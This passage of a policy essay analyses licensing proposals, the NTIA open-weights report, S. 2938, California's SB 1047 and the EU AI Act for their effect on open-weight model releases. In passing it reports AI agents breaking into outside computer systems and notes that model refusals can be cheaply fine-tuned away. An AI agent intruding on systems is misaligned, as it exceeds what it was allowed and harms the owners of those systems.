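In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor answered the first proposals with an essay called *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the knowledge needed to build language models was already widespread and that training costs were falling quickly. Criminals and hostile states would not apply for licences, they said, and stopping them from building models would require extraordinary surveillance of computing. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to strengthen society's defences against particular harms, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. They also warned that licensing would leave people dependent on a few similar models, so a single flaw could affect very many users at once.

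The argument that licensing is infeasible is weaker for the most expensive models. Altman told the senators that training them requires advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain over which the United States has considerable control. A regulator can probably find a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but it will have more trouble finding everyone who can reach the same capability for much less a few years later. Licensing might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it. A delay may still be valuable if defenders use the time well, but it does not justify permanently requiring licenses for every model of that strength.

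In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Jeremy Howard objected to licensing mainly because he feared it would concentrate power to a dangerous degree and leave the public less able to defend itself. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee in advance that people will use it safely. A regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would end up restricting access to the model itself. The companies that built the strongest models, and the governments that supervised them, would still have full use of them, while everyone else would get a limited service or nothing.

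Some supporters of a new agency partly shared this worry. Marcus warned the senators that regulatory capture could produce rules that only big firms could meet. Blumenthal said that rules can help large companies grow and shut out competitors, and that an agency without scientific expertise would be no match for the companies it supervised. His framework with Hawley included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Altman saw some benefit in having only a few developers at the frontier, since there would be fewer to watch. That is a sensible point about supervision, but it also means a licensing agency might find a concentrated market convenient.

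How much licensing would concentrate power depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and how readily the agency approves open releases. A high threshold would exempt most open developers. The few that still needed a license would be those able to compete with OpenAI and Google. Refusing them would do the most to entrench the leaders, so a threshold alone does not resolve Howard's concern about concentrated power.

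IBM suggested avoiding the problem by regulating particular uses of AI. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, told the senators that the strictest rules should apply where AI poses the greatest risk to people, and she resisted creating a new agency. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it would be hard to classify under a law based on uses. Her objection is stronger for models with published weights, because their developers seldom see how they are used.

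### The argument for a check before release

The main reply to Howard is that publication is irreversible. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that open release has helped research, competition and the discovery of flaws, but they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess the risks thoroughly before deciding whether to publish, including by testing what people could do with a model after fine-tuning it. If full publication was too risky, a developer could preserve some of the benefits by releasing the model in stages or giving researchers special access.

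This is a good argument for finding out what a model can do before publishing it, but a weaker one for giving a government the final decision. A developer could carry out the assessment itself, an auditor could check it, or a law could require the developer to publish the results. Supporters of licensing must also argue that a developer under commercial pressure will sometimes release a model despite bad results, and that an official would decide better. Seger and colleagues supported government oversight where the stakes are high enough, but an official can also err by refusing too often.

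The alternatives also don't provide everything that open release does. Special access might let a university test a model for hidden flaws, but the developer would still choose who gets it and could end it later. Howard objects to this dependence on the developer, while a regulator worried about weapons would prefer restricted access because the developer keeps that control. Better testing would narrow this disagreement for models that prove harmless, but it would not settle what to do with a model that is both very useful and very dangerous.

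### The Commerce Department's choice of monitoring

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report drew on existing research and more than 300 public comments. The NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks so that the government could act later, or accepting and promoting openness.

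The report used marginal risk as its standard. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it found clear harm from fake sexual images, and it also pointed to such images of children. The NTIA found the evidence much less certain for weapons and cyberattacks. It also counted the benefits of open weights, which let developers with less money take part, weaken the control of a few large companies, and let people use a model without sending their data to anyone else.

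The NTIA concluded that the evidence at that time did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It therefore recommended that the government continually collect evidence about the capabilities and effects of models, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and act if the risk became too high, which could include restricting access to a class of models. One indicator was the time open models took to catch up with closed ones, since a dangerous ability in a closed model gives some warning of what people may soon be able to download.

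The NTIA would reconsider if the marginal risk of open weights became substantial and the benefits no longer outweighed it. It left the exact thresholds for the government to develop. That was reasonable given the evidence, but it made the promise to act hard to test, because officials could disagree about whether a model had crossed an undefined threshold. Monitoring also works only if the government learns about a model's capabilities before someone publishes its weights. Voluntary cooperation may not be enough for that, so the report's conclusion is compatible with a law that requires developers to test their models and share the results.

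### From licences to compulsory evaluation

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the department could change that definition only with Congress's approval. Developers would have to hand over any materials the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights.

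Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and the bill defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Selling access to a closed model also counts as deployment. The minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation. A training run of this size costs roughly $100 million by one estimate, which equals a hundred days of minimum fines.

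The bill stops short of licensing because it sets no standard that a model must pass. The department would test the model and give the developer a report on its risks, but the bill does not authorise it to block a release over bad results. A developer that has taken part and supplied everything requested could apparently publish the weights whatever the results. The duty to hand over materials may even burden closed developers more than open ones, because they would have to give the government the kind of material that they keep secret and open developers publish.

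The programme could still delay releases. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test and does not specify whether a developer has "participated" when it signs up, when testing begins or when the report arrives, so a cautious company might wait for the report. Open and closed developers would face the same uncertainty, so this would not by itself be a barrier to open release.

The bill's treatment of derivatives is a more serious problem. A covered developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, and the bill does not define that phrase. If a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a volunteer fine-tunes it at home and posts the result, the system still exceeds the threshold even though the volunteer's own training costs almost nothing. If the change is substantial, the volunteer would have to join a federal testing programme or face fines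 of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not exempt small developers or open projects. A definition based on the modifier's own spending on compute would remove most of this burden.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill leaves open the possibility of licensing later. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. This addresses the NTIA's complaint about missing evidence better than the 2023 framework did. Open developers might still worry that a temporary testing programme would lead to a licensing agency.

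The bill had not become law by mid-September 2026. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, but the Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. The contents page of a broader 2026 draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn repeats the headings of the bill's main provisions, so the proposal may survive in another form.

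By then, lawmakers were also discussing stronger government powers again, even though President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation that would give the government a veto. The Frontier Act, a House bill, would license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

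### Which objections apply only to licensing

Howard's argument about power applies most strongly to licensing, because a licence lets an official refuse a release. A law that only requires a company to publish its test results doesn't give officials that power. The distinction therefore mattered when a California committee later denied that SB 1047 was a licensing regime, whatever other burdens the bill imposed.

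The feasibility objection applies only partly to reporting laws. Criminals will ignore a reporting law as readily as a licensing law. But a reporting law aims to inform the public and the government about the models of a few large, visible companies, so it can achieve much of its purpose by covering only those companies. A licensing system meant to keep a capability out of circulation fails if one capable developer anywhere publishes it.

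Fixed costs, responsibility for derivatives and duties to control a model after release can also discourage open developers, even under a law that requires no licence. WLRN describes a 2026 House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies developing advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down. If that duty extended to downloaded copies, an open developer would find it harder to meet than a requirement to get a licence from a willing regulator.

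The NTIA's conclusion also weakens the case for a licensing agency that would have refused open releases based on the evidence available in 2024, but not the case for mandatory testing.

None of these proposals took effect, so they could have acted as barriers only if developers held back weights in anticipation. The prospect of licensing evidently did not deter Meta, the largest open developer of the period, which published the Llama 2 weights two months after Altman's testimony and continued to release larger models during the debate. Meta's releases do not rule out an effect on smaller companies.

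## California's SB 1047

SB 1047 came much closer to becoming law than any of the federal licensing proposals. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. The California legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether a model could help cause a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

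*California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, lists ten rounds of amendments. Several rewrote the clauses that most worried open developers, so an objection that was valid in March could be out of date by September.

### The February draft

The first version of Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that performed about as well on common benchmarks. It set no minimum training cost, so as training methods improved, the bill would have covered cheaper models that reached the same performance.

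Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

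A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it also had to add safeguards to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause a disaster.

Developers of open-weight models had good reason to dislike this draft. The shutdown duty covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying whose computers. Any copy of the model counted as a derivative, modified or not, no matter how much training someone had added. Developers also had to guard against people using the model to create a dangerous derivative, but preventing this is very hard once the weights are public.

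The draft would have created an advisory committee on open-source AI to write testing guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities, and to advise on incentives, such as tax credits, for open developers whose models the bill did not cover. This support would therefore have gone to developers the bill barely affected.

The table compares the February draft with the version that an Assembly committee proposed in June and the final text.

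| Clause | February 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only training and copies the developer controls |
| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Yes | No | No |
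| Fine-tuning that makes the modifier a developer | No threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance, with tests that "reasonably exclude" danger | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Certificate required before release from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026 |
| Open-source representation | Advisory committee | One of five board seats, plus the committee | One of nine board seats |

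### How legislators narrowed the shutdown duty

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version, called the shutdown capability a "kill switch". That phrase suggests a mechanism inside the model that could disable every copy. Developers of open-weight models could not have offered such a mechanism, and people who build products on downloaded models would not have wanted it.

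Amendments of 5 June limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. They also excluded copies obtained under a standard licence without separate negotiation, the usual way to obtain open weights. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the wording hard to interpret. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a simpler definition and assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

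The final definition of a full shutdown covers the training of a model, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and derivatives the developer controls. A company that published a model's weights and also ran a chatbot on the same model would have needed a way to stop the chatbot and any other copies on its own or rented servers, but not a copy on a student's laptop. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms this reading. Similarly, developers would have had to report only incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives under their control.

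Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, thought this exception was too generous. He pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that nobody can shut down an open model once people have copied it, so the bill excused open developers from the duty because they could not perform it. He is right that the exception leaves the danger in place, but it also means that the shutdown clause in the final bill was no barrier to open release. The clause was stricter for closed developers, who would have had to be able to shut down every copy in use.

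### From exemption to audit

By June, the drafters had renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". The Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test, and said this would prevent companies from training frontier models. The first point was fair, but the second was exaggerated, because an unsure developer could train the model under the bill's precautions, test it and then claim the exemption.

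The Assembly committee removed the exemption for models weaker than one already shown to be safe. It saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as risky and then fully exempting some of them. Mowshowitz had valued the exemption because it let developers of such models avoid the remaining duties by declaring that they qualified. Open developers often did, since their models tended to be weaker than the best closed ones. Without the exemption, a company with an unremarkable open model above the size threshold would have had to write a protocol, test the model and pay for audits, like any other developer above the threshold.

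The same committee made outside audits compulsory. Under its version, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Release would therefore have depended on another party's approval, although the committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The auditor would have certified compliance with the rules without deciding whether the model should exist. But an auditor worried about its reputation would have had much the same reason as a government official to be cautious about weights that could not be withdrawn once released.

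The final text dropped the certificate and brought the audits forward. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an unofficial copy of that text, requires an independent audit every year from 2026. Developers would have had to publish a redacted report and give the state attorney general the full version on request. A bad report could have led to a lawsuit, but developers would not have needed a good one to publish weights. Dropping the certificate was probably one of the most useful late changes for open developers, though it attracted less attention than the kill switch.

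The committee's version of the bill created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules, with one seat for the open-source community. Legislators later added experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, which brought the board to nine members, still with one open-source seat. The board had to approve regulations on thresholds and audits, so the seat carried some influence, but one vote in nine could not have blocked a rule. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would probably have excluded employees of the largest open developers.

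### Who answers for a modified model

Under the February draft, the original developer remained responsible for a model even after someone else modified it. The amendments of 5 June transferred responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original training compute. The original developer had to tell others how much compute it had used so that they could calculate that threshold. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

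The two rules set the same threshold for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27, the percentage rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone added 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but the fixed rule transferred responsibility at 3% of the original compute. The fixed threshold was therefore better for developers of very large models, and it could be applied without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. The European Union later chose a proportional threshold of one third.

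In August, Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not be a "developer" and would have no duties under the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed this change among the bill's protections for open source in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A state agency could revise the compute thresholds from 2027, but it could not change the dollar figures.

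The $10 million limit would not have mattered at first. A modifier had to exceed both the cost and compute limits to become a developer, and if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the compute limit of 3 × 10^25 would have cost $30 million. The $10 million limit would have started to matter once computing became about two-thirds cheaper, or if the agency lowered the compute limit.

This rule protected people who modify models, but not the companies that publish them. A hospital group that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a covered open model for medical work would have had no duty to test, audit or report. The original developer, however, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or helping to cause a disaster. If the hospital's copy turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general could have asked whether the original developer had done enough before release.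 Raising the threshold for modifiers does not reduce the original developer's duty, and may leave it responsible for more copies.

A drafting problem in the final text complicates this account. The text defines a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the hospital's cheap modification would not have produced a derivative. The sponsors' summary, however, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

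A court would have had to choose between the two readings, but the original developer could not have relied much on the literal one. The developer's tests would still have had to assess the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A court could also have found that the original model helped cause the harm, however it classified the modified copy.

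### The committee's doubt about fine-tuning

Under the fixed threshold, the original developer would have to ensure the safety of a model that others could fine-tune with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the 10^26 that made a model subject to the bill. The Assembly committee that introduced the threshold wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

It illustrated the problem with GPT-4, which had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

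To see how large the gap is, imagine a model that used exactly 10^26 operations to train on 13 trillion tokens, and assume that each token of fine-tuning costs as much compute as a token of training:

- The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations allows 30% of 13 trillion, or 3.9 trillion tokens of fine-tuning.
- Dividing 3.9 trillion by 200,000 gives 19.5 million.

The developer would therefore be responsible for modifications up to about twenty million times as large as one that can change the model's behaviour. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used 305 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the number possible below the threshold.

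The comparison is limited because the figures for GPT-4 may be wrong and the model was too small for the bill to cover. A change in behaviour is also not necessarily dangerous, since 100 examples might only teach a model to answer politely or in a particular format. Removing a model's refusals is fairly cheap, but teaching it expert knowledge that it lacks would take much more data. The numbers do show that a developer cannot test every modification it might be responsible for. It can, however, test the most likely attacks and estimate how much more harm a more determined attacker could cause.

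The committee's remedy was to let regulators update the thresholds from 2027 as evidence improved. The August amendment limited this, because regulators could not have classified anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $10 million would still pay for 1.3 trillion tokens of fine-tuning in the same example, about 6.5 million times the 200,000 tokens that can begin to change a model's behaviour.

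A much lower threshold would have made thousands of small companies and hobbyists responsible for testing models they did not build. Leaving the duty with the original developer makes more sense, as long as the law does not require the developer's tests to catch everything.

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The June version of the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent. The amendments of 5 June specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but a developer still had to give some assurance about the result, including for copies it would never see.

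The August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's own conduct. Calvin noted that this is the most common standard in existing liability law and that it depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. A court would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. If a criminal found an unforeseeable way to make a model dangerous, a developer that had tested the model properly would have had a much better defence than under the June text.

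Courts would also have compared the protocol with those of other companies that had developed "comparably powerful models". Most companies at the frontier keep their weights private and can monitor users, so a court might have judged an open developer's precautions inferior because they lacked monitoring. No single factor was conclusive under the bill, so an open developer could still have argued that the comparison was unfair.

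### Taking an open model through the final bill

SB 1047 would have applied to a company planning to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and then publish the weights. Both figures are above the bill's thresholds.

Before training, the company would have needed cybersecurity suited to the model's risks, a way to shut down its own copies, and a written safety protocol, which it would have had to publish with redactions. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense even if the company plans to release them, because it does not know whether it should until it has tested the model.

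SB 1047 would have required the company to test whether its model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Its protocol would have had to explain how the tests dealt with later modification, so the company would probably have had to fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities emerged. It would also have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. This is demanding work, but the company could have done all of it before releasing the weights.

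**Safeguards and attribution.** If the tests revealed no serious danger, the company would have needed few extra safeguards. Otherwise, it would have had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from contributing to a critical harm. For an open developer, this would have meant protections that survive fine-tuning. The company would also have had to make the model's actions traceable, which is difficult when the model runs on other people's computers, but only as far as was reasonably possible.

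The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier drafts had directed developers to "refrain" from such a release, and the Assembly committee changed this to a ban. The ban was not itself phrased as a duty of care, so a company that tested diligently but misjudged the danger might still have violated it.

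After releasing a model, the company would have had to commission annual audits, send the attorney general a statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. It would also have had to review its safeguards each year, but if it had published the model's weights, it could have applied what it learned only to its own copies and to later models.

Legislators added the word "materially" in August so that a developer would not be responsible for harm to which its model contributed nothing important. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's help. If so, the developer would not have materially enabled the harm. This test resembles marginal risk, although a judge would apply it to a particular attack after the fact and a developer would have to estimate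 the result before releasing the model.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but "elsewhere" could not mean another covered model or its derivatives. If a rival had already published a covered model that explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, our company could not have used this exclusion to justify publishing a second model with the same information. It might still have argued, under the rule on causation, that an attacker would have used the rival's model anyway. The exclusion would have prevented each release from automatically lowering the standard for the next, while the rule on causation would have partly allowed it. It is hard to predict how a court would have reconciled the two.

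Fines would have applied only if a violation caused actual harm, such as injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, the maximum fine would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. Since critical harms were those involving mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, a company's lawyers would have worried mainly about damages awards.

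The final bill would not have prevented the open release of a model that stays harmless after serious attempts to misuse it. The company would have had more paperwork and expense, most of which a closed developer would also have faced. If cheap fine-tuning could make a model dangerous, the bill could have prohibited publishing its weights while allowing the company to offer it as a well-guarded chatbot. This barrier to open release would have been deliberate and would have depended on the model's danger.

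Models with uncertain test results are the difficult cases. A company might find that its model helps somewhat with a cyberattack but not know how much more help a skilled attacker could get from it. Because publishing the weights can't be undone, an open developer's lawyers might well have advised against it, even where a closed developer could have released the model cautiously.

### Llama 3.1 and the moving threshold

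SB 1047's requirements would not have applied to the largest open model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published it in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, and reported that training had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the bill's 10^26 threshold. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the training compute would have cost about $38 million, which is also well below the bill's cost threshold.

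The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1, so the model's release is poor evidence that developers did not fear the bill. Any effect would have appeared with the next generation of Llama models, which might have crossed the threshold.

The effective compute threshold would also have risen over time. Legislators required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, which dismayed Mowshowitz because $100 million buys more compute every year. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost only $70 million. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing got cheaper and training methods improved, open developers could have built steadily stronger models outside the law, as long as they could stay competitive without spending more than $100 million on a model.

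### The critics and the drafts they addressed

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made one of the more careful arguments against the bill in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI in late July 2024. He acknowledged that Wiener had narrowed the bill and that some critics were attacking clauses that no longer existed. But the draft still required developers to provide reasonable assurance about derivatives of their models. Lee wrote that Meta probably can't stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, so the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

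Lee compared this with requiring a truck manufacturer to certify that nobody would turn its trucks into bombs. Language models may help defenders more than attackers, but he could not tell whether the bill let a company weigh one effect against the other. Company lawyers tend to choose the safest reading of an ambiguous law when the possible liability runs to millions of dollars. He feared that the best models would be closed and the open ones much weaker.

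The change to reasonable care three weeks later weakened Lee's argument about cautious lawyers but did not refute it. Developers no longer had to give an assurance about every derivative, and the stricter test of causation protected them from some claims. But the final bill still made them responsible for derivatives, and it did not specify whether benefits could make a risk reasonable.

Meta, the developer of the largest open models, had the most direct interest of any company. It opposed the bill on similar grounds, arguing that liability for what other people did with a model would discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, campaigned against the bill and wanted the law to punish people who misuse models instead of regulating the models' development. No amendment could have satisfied the firm, because its objection was to the bill's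 basic approach. Opponents also warned that developers might face criminal charges. Earlier drafts required statements under penalty of perjury, but the August amendments removed that requirement.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune on 6 August 2024 that the bill would hurt open-source developers and academic researchers. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might shut down, and she objected to holding the original developer responsible for later misuse. The June amendments had already addressed the first concern by exempting derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. Her second objection applied to the draft then before the Assembly and, to a lesser degree, to the final text.

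Andrew Ng, another prominent computer scientist, said at a July event with Wiener that he would struggle to know exactly what he had to do to comply. The final bill set a familiar legal standard and provided for official guidance, but the first guidance was not due until January 2027, a year after audits were to begin. Developers of open-weight models would have had to make irreversible release decisions in the meantime.

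### What supporters replied

Wiener told the same audience that he supported open source and did not intend to shut it down. His amendments are fairly good evidence of this, since he limited the shutdown duty, exempted most people who fine-tune models and accepted a minimum cost that excluded small developers. The Assembly committee argued that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched what the leading companies already claimed to do. This argument was more convincing about the cost of testing than about responsibility for derivatives, which the committee itself had expressed doubts about.

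The sponsors' summary pointed out that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary liability law. If someone used a negligently released model to cause a disaster, the victims could sue whether or not SB 1047 passed. Some predictions about the bill therefore look exaggerated, because the veto did not remove this legal risk. But besides clarifying existing duties, the bill would have given the attorney general new powers, required audits, and banned certain releases before any harm had occurred.

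Mowshowitz defended the bill's most controversial part, the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuned versions of its model. He thought someone who added more than a quarter of the original compute could reasonably take over that responsibility. But he strongly disagreed that any fine-tuning should end it, because a developer could then add easily removed safeguards and disclaim what followed. He also said, in a remark Lee quoted, that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, that was a sign the model should have been stopped.

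That last argument works only if the releases the law stops are dangerous ones. It is strong for a model that can help a novice build a weapon after an afternoon of fine-tuning, but weaker for one that is probably safe but whose developer cannot accept even a small risk of a very large lawsuit. Lee and Mowshowitz largely agreed that the bill might stop some open releases. They disagreed about how dangerous those models were likely to be, and therefore about how much it mattered if a cautious company withheld a safe one.

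### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments mostly made the bill milder.

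Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists its return to the Senate for possible reconsideration as the last action. An override would have needed two-thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on size and cost. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and that they applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence of what AI systems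 can do.

Newsom did not cite open source among his reasons for vetoing the bill. He did mention that it might harm innovation, which could include open development, and the campaign by open-source advocates may have influenced him. But he did not say in his veto message that the bill would have stopped open releases. His complaint that it left out smaller models even suggests that protecting open releases was not his aim, since a law covering those models would have affected many more open developers than SB 1047. California's next attempt, SB 53, kept a compute threshold but focused on transparency.

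## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers many of the same issues as SB 1047, entered into force on 1 August 2024, before Newsom vetoed that bill. It includes rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Open models have lighter duties under these rules unless they are classed as posing "systemic risk". This class roughly corresponds to frontier models, so its rules are the most likely to act as a barrier to open release.

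The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

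### Two levels of duty

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Open models are exempt from the first two requirements of Article 53 and from appointing a representative.

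The European Commission (2025) explained the reasons in its July 2025 guidelines. Open models help research and the economy, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain.

All the exemptions end if a model poses systemic risk. Article 55 then also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

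| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
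| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is modest because an open developer that wants people to use its model will write much of the documentation anyway. It is probably too small to persuade many companies to publish the weights of models they would otherwise sell access to. The economic model of openness rules would also predict this.

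### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. Llama 3.1 405B, which was too small to be covered by SB 1047, was trained with almost four times that amount. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as how widely businesses use it.

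A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. According to Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, early notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class. It must provide evidence, such as benchmark results, and carry out the extra duties while the European Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. But it accepts that the standard for "most advanced" rises over time, which could help open developers, whose models are often weaker than the best closed ones. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been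 among the strongest in 2024 but would have a decent case for exclusion if it came out in 2026.

The guidelines also do not count the compute used to train a larger model when a smaller one is trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. A company could therefore train a very large closed model and publish a small one distilled from it that stays below 10^25, although it would have to count the compute used to generate private training data for the small model.

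### Which releases qualify as open

Under the guidelines, a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because a company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for permission.

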